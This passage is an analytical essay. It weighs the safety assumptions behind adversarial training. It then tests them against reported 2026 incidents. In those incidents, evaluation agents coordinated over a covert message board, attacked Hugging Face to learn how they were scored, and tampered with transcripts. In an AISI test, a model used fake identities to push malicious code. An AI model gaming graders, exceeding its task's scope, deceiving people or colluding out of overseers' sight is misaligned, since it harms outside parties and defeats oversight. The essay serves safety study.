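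The paper therefore recommends smaller problems with clearer measures of success. Researchers could test one kind of harm at a time instead of combining copyright, fairness and toxicity in one score, and use open models so that others can repeat the experiment. Kurakin and colleagues' test has a clear measure of success. An attack succeeds only if the model calls a particular tool with almost exactly the right inputs, which a simple program can check without a language model as judge. But most of the target actions are harmless, such as adding an entry to a health log, and a model that follows a stranger's harmless instruction might still refuse a dangerous one.

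## Why training adversaries seemed safe to run and their policies safe to field

Whether an adversary is safe to run and whether the policy trained against it is safe to field are separate judgments, and either can be right when the other is wrong. For example, a policy trained against a harmless adversary may still be fragile.

The table lists five assumptions behind running the adversary and three behind fielding the policy. Those marked "stated" appear in Pinto and colleagues' 2017 paper, and those marked "inferred" follow from how their method works.

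| Needed to | Assumption | Stated or inferred | Where it holds | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | The adversary acts only through the channel its designer gave it | Stated | Programs whose only output is a few numbers | Output that can carry commands, such as text or code |
| Run | It aims only at the protagonist's failure | Stated, as a description of its reward | Small networks with one way to score | Easier ways to raise the score |
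| Run | It stays inside a simulator | Stated | Physics simulators | A real machine or an internet connection |
| Run | It has no stake beyond the episode | Inferred | Episodes that reset completely | Files or messages that outlast an episode |
| Run | Its makers discard it after training | Inferred | Adversaries that are useless elsewhere | An adversary that works on other targets |
| Field | Real disturbances fall within the training set | Stated, as a hypothesis | Errors that someone has measured | Larger disturbances, or other kinds |
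| Field | Nature does not choose disturbances in response to the policy | Inferred | Friction, mass, most weather | People or programs that learn the policy's habits |
| Field | The trained adversary found the worst case | Stated | Games small enough to solve exactly | A better attacker with the same budget |

### Running the adversary

The adversary in Hopper is a small network with about 5,000 parameters and two outputs, which the simulator applies at each step as a force on the foot. Pinto and colleagues describe an adversary that pushes at pre-defined locations. The code gives it no other way to act, so it cannot write a file or send a message.

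Any surprise would most likely come from a bug in the simulator. If some rapid sequence of pushes made the physics calculation go wrong and threw Hopper into the air, the adversary might well learn to use it. The researchers would lose some training time and discover the bug.

The paper also says that the adversary earns reward only for the protagonist's failure. This describes what training reinforces, but for a network this small, with a single score, it is safe to infer that the trained network pursues nothing else. Its aim is destructive, but a simulated fall is the only damage that counts towards it. This would change if the adversary had another way to raise its score. For example, if it could edit the protagonist's reward count, it would get the same credit as for a well-timed push, and the edit would probably be easier.

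Pinto and colleagues openly rely on the simulator. They compare the simplest kind of adversary to a driving instructor who fights a student for control of a dual-control car. They point out that because their adversary is simulated, a designer can give it "super-powers" that the protagonist lacks.

Few engineers would give a program that earns reward for wrecking a real machine more control over it than the machine's own controller has. In a simulator, the extra power does no physical damage and makes training more useful. The case for giving an adversary super-powers therefore depends entirely on keeping it in the simulator, disconnected from real equipment.

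The paper does not discuss whether the adversary has a stake in anything beyond the episode, but the training method answers the question. When the adversary tries a push $b_t$, the algorithm credits that push with the damage that follows in the same episode:

$$G_t = -\sum_{k=t}^{T-1} r(s_k, a_k, b_k)$$

The sum of rewards stops at the last step of an episode. The simulator then puts Hopper back at the start, and only the networks' parameters carry over. If the adversary held back in one episode to do more damage in the next, it would earn less reward in the first, and the algorithm would never credit its restraint for the later damage. Training would therefore tend to remove this behavior.

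The adversary's only lasting influence is on what the protagonist learns from its pushes. In principle, it could teach the protagonist a bad habit in one round and exploit it in a later one. Training does not reward this plan, again because credit for the later damage never reaches the earlier pushes. A program that could reason about later rounds might follow such a plan without having practiced it, but Hopper's adversary cannot reason this way because it only maps eleven input numbers to two output numbers.

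The published algorithm returns both policies, and the method doesn't require anyone to delete the adversary, which a researcher may want to keep for later tests. This hardly matters for Hopper, because the saved adversary can only push a simulated foot. It matters much more for a language model that has learned to write attacks, because those attacks may work on other people's systems.

All five assumptions are therefore well founded for a force-limited program in a physics simulator, and the narrow channel alone would be enough to make it safe. A program that can only push a simulated foot could have any aim, plan years ahead and stay on a disk forever without hurting anyone. The other four assumptions, about its aims, confinement, interest in the future and disposal, become important once it can do something else.

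### Fielding the policy

Pinto and colleagues hypothesize that a policy robust to "all disturbances" will also be robust to differences between training and use, so that a robot trained on carpet can walk on ice. They acknowledge that sampling all possible disturbances is impractical, and propose a policy that is robust to any disturbance their adversary creates. This second claim is much narrower, and it is the one their training method directly addresses.

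The narrower claim is enough when someone has measured the errors a robot will face and set the limits to match, but not when the limit is a cap on force set low enough for the protagonist to learn, because real gusts may exceed it.

The assumption that nature does not respond to the policy comes from the paper's examples, such as friction and mass, which do not depend on where the robot is weakest. Suppose a walking robot falls only if it is pushed from the left during one particular twentieth of its stride. If pushes come at random times, half from each side, one in forty knocks it over, but someone who has watched it walk can knock it over every time with the same force.

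The response does not have to be hostile. If drivers notice that a self-driving car always brakes for them, some will start to cut in front of it just to save time. The car will then meet its most difficult situations more often than it did in testing. If an engineer had measured how often drivers cut in before the car was introduced, the figure would no longer apply, even if it was correct at the time.

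The third assumption is that the adversary found the worst case. Pinto and colleagues call the learned adversary "optimal", although their method only approximates a solution to the game. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, describes one way an adversary can miss serious weaknesses, citing a 2017 experiment by Papernot and colleagues. They trained image classifiers to resist small changes to their inputs. The classifiers then resisted typical attacks, but altered images made to fool a different model still fooled them. This is called *gradient masking* because the training hides the gradual slope that an attacker follows towards an error without removing the error.

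The same thing could happen with pushes. Suppose an adversary may use any force up to 0.6, and the protagonist is unaffected by forces below 0.5 but falls at anything stronger. An adversary that starts near 0.1 tries slightly stronger and slightly weaker pushes and keeps the ones that do more damage. None of them does any damage, so training doesn't move it towards 0.5, and the protagonist looks robust. An adversary that had learned to push at 0.55 by training against another robot would knock this one over at once.

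If the search found the worst case, nature's behavior would matter less, because no opponent with the same moves and information could do more damage on average, even one that responded to the protagonist. If the search was poor, weaknesses remain within the budget, and the policy is safe only while nobody looks for them. This is a practical concern, since new attackers have beaten defended Go programs.

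### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, two organizations gave capable AI agents an attack task and found that the agents had gone much further than intended. The agents were general-purpose language models trying to break into practice targets. They had no protagonist to train, and neither case involved robust adversarial reinforcement learning. For the main model in OpenAI's evaluation, this is an inference from the model's purpose and task, because OpenAI withheld some details of its training. The two cases still help test the five assumptions about running an adversary, because they show which ones depend on the adversary being simple.

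OpenAI's evaluation used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data, called a *flag*, as proof. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and intended each one to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened next. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research joined the investigation.

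About 1,200 agents found one another through an internal service they used to install software. They turned part of that service into a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They found working login credentials exposed on the internet and eventually ran their own code on the company's servers.

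The agents' main motive seems to have been learning how the evaluation was scored. ExploitGym's creators estimate that about 30–40% of its targets cannot be broken into through the specified flaw, so an agent given one of these could pass only by cheating. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. They hoped records of other runs, stored at Hugging Face, would show how this check worked.

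As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had. Their mistake was understandable, since the benchmark's public code does penalize an agent that first sees its flag by an unintended route, as a reader pointed out in a LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*.

Each of the five assumptions either fails here or no longer offers any protection. The agents' permission to install software gave them a wider channel than it seemed to. Using the service left traces that other agents could read, so an agent could use it to send messages. Hopper's adversary has no equivalent way to send messages, because the simulator uses up each push and nothing else reads it.

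The confinement also failed, since the agents reached a real company's computers. OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

The agents had the fairly narrow aim of getting a passing score. A narrow aim limits a program's behavior only if there are few ways to achieve it, and these agents could think of many. They considered replacing the target with an easier one, tampering with the records of their own actions and interfering with the scorer. Many recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but joined in because they thought it would help. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. At least one agent judged the plan malicious and stayed out.

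Many agents were also willing to help the others even when it put them at some disadvantage, which a reward for their own score would not explain. METR notes a simpler explanation than loyalty. According to one researcher, the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, and they may have taken requests on the message board as instructions. The investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training.

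The assumption about the episode failed in a similar way. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts, because the results might help other agents. Others set up scripts to send back information about the scorer after their runs had ended. This is weaker evidence of concern for the future than it may seem. Recruiting agents looked for others that had almost used up their budgets and told some of them that their scores were already lost, so these agents had little left to sacrifice.

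A run's effects continued after it ended, because the messages stayed where later agents could read them. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes how the agent that created the message board passed its accumulated work to a successor with more computing budget as its own ran low. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls the main model an internal research prototype that the company had not intended to release. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted this adversary after the incident, when the agents had already done the damage.

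METR's account has limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, and their work mostly covered July 7 to 13. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where noted. The roughly 1,300 transcripts were too long for people to read, so the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of that model, and the researchers found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The message board and the break-in are well documented, but the account of the agents' motives is less certain because it depends more on which passages the model picked out.

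### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, had a similar experience with a different setup. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. To measure what the models could do, AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity.

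Agents took 19 actions against real people or organizations, across ten of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in their 44 runs combined. Several of the 19 actions were part of one continuous effort, so the number of runs is a better measure of how common the behavior was.

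In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm to anyone. AISI's security team noticed the activity from unusual network traffic and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

AISI itself had connected the agents to the internet, so they did not break out of their test environment. It had assumed that a model with a task inside a simulated network would direct its efforts there, and was therefore relying on the agent's aim rather than on confinement to a simulator or a narrow channel. That assumption failed for much the same reason as in OpenAI's evaluation. According to AISI, the agent acted as it did to complete its task, and deception was a by-product. An error in some prompts had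 made the task look impossible without going beyond its scope, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

The runs were not fully separate either. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI could end a run and isolate the machine, but an agent's posts on a public website stayed there until someone removed them.

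In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the evaluation in a simulation to test whether the model's behavior could be excused by a belief that everything was simulated. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar but weaker results. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that evaluators should take bad behavior seriously even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

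Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms the nine runs out of 43 and notes that the safeguards on its generally available models were off. Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered the behavior severe. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested but disagree about why newer models did better. One explanation is better training, and the other is that newer models more often detect that they are being tested. If the second is right, good test results are weaker evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere.

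Anthropic had also found four incidents in which it wrongly believed its models were confined. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that an outside partner had built the evaluations. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. In each incident, Claude gained unauthorized access to somebody's real system.

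Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents because it left out a set of runs that also had internet access. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious. Four in 481 million is not a meaningful failure rate, because many of the transcripts had nothing to do with hacking and most gave no sign of an internet connection. But the omission in the first search shows that a developer may not know which of its simulators are cut off from the internet.

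Both AISI and Anthropic had relied on assumptions that a designer can avoid. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) argues that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Hopper's simulator already meets this standard, because it would contain a much more capable adversary just as well if that adversary could still only push.

The standard is harder to meet with language-model attackers such as OpenAI's GPT-Red. Its designers limit what it may edit to try to recreate the narrow channel of a physics simulator. But an attacker's text can contain instructions or code that another program may act on, so the designers also have to control what happens to the text after the attacker writes it.

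### When the training target is another model

Pinto and colleagues set out to build an adversary. "AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems" argues that developers can also create one by accident, when they use one model to help train another. A common example of such a *helper* is a reward model, which learns from human ratings to score answers so that people do not have to read them all. Training then searches for the main model $\pi$ whose answers get the highest average score:

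$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[H(x)\right] = \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[Q(x) + \big(H(x) - Q(x)\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an answer from the main model, $H(x)$ is the helper's score, and $Q(x)$ is the answer's true quality. The difference $H(x) - Q(x)$ is the helper's error. Training can raise $H(x)$ by improving the answers or by finding answers that the helper overrates, and it rewards both equally. If the helper stays fixed, the main model is in the same position as an attacker with a frozen victim, even though nobody intended an attack.

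There is good evidence that this happens. Reward models for language can give high scores to gibberish, so developers usually add a penalty on unusual text, as AdvGame does. Human judges make similar mistakes. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* mentions an experiment in which a robot learned to fool its human raters by appearing to grasp an object.

The essay rates the risk as high when the main model earns reward from a learned helper. It rates imitation as less risky, because the model only has to match human examples and gains nothing by fooling anyone. It also rates helpers that only inspect a finished model as less risky, since the model gets no training signal for deceiving them. FAR.AI describes these ratings as subjective.

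The essay adds the caveat that the "adversary" might be a relatively stupid optimization process such as stochastic gradient descent. This is less reassuring the more common the helper's mistakes are and the harder the process searches. Suppose the helper mistakenly gives its highest score to one answer in a million. A developer who generates 16 answers and keeps the one with the top score has a 0.0016% chance of picking such an answer. With a million answers, the chance is about 63%. Reinforcement learning can find one in fewer attempts if the helper scores some other answers slightly too high, because it can build on those.

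FAR.AI argues that weak optimizers are often strong enough to fool a network. Many methods for doing so are much simpler than the network, and the first attacker to beat KataGo needed far less training than KataGo had. This evidence is suggestive, but the conditions favored the attackers. The simple methods usually need the victim's gradients, whereas a model in reinforcement learning normally gets only a score. KataGo was also frozen, while developers can keep correcting a reward model during training if they notice the trick in time.

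A trick can also succeed without being dangerous. The essay describes a hypothetical self-driving car that earns 1 point for arriving, 3 for circling the block when it sees certain stickers on road signs, and −10 for crashing. Someone could use the stickers to waste the passengers' time, but the car's rewards would still discourage crashing.

Pope objects that gradient descent will not change how it works to defeat an alignment technique. This is compatible with the argument about helpers, which requires only that training keep reinforcing whatever scores well. A weak optimizer therefore affects how likely the problem is and how soon it appears, but not whether the incentive exists.

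The agents in OpenAI's evaluation were much stronger optimizers than those the caveat describes. They believed that a model would read and grade their transcripts, and they worked hard to fool it. METR found clear interest in tampering with transcripts among at least 20% of the agents it studied, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small false entries that agents had made as tests. In the cases METR saw, the agents wrote about deceiving the automated scorer, not people.

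This was an evaluation, so fooling the grader earned the agents no training reward. The essay predicted less trouble in such cases, unless a model understood its situation and had long-term objectives. These agents mostly seem to have been trying to pass the test, which suggests that a short-term aim can be enough to cause trouble. That aim may have come from earlier training. OpenAI has said that agents were already using unauthorized message boards during training in May.

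FAR.AI gave only a 20% chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, so it favors methods that still work when a helper has weaknesses. Developers can keep the main model from querying any helper it does not need for training. They can also return the main model to an earlier version from time to time and retrain it with the latest helper. The helper then only has to avoid falling for the same trick repeatedly, rather than catch every trick the first time. If the retrained model differs greatly from the one it replaces, the old one may have been exploiting the helper. This comparison requires extra training and cannot detect a trick that still fools the latest helper.
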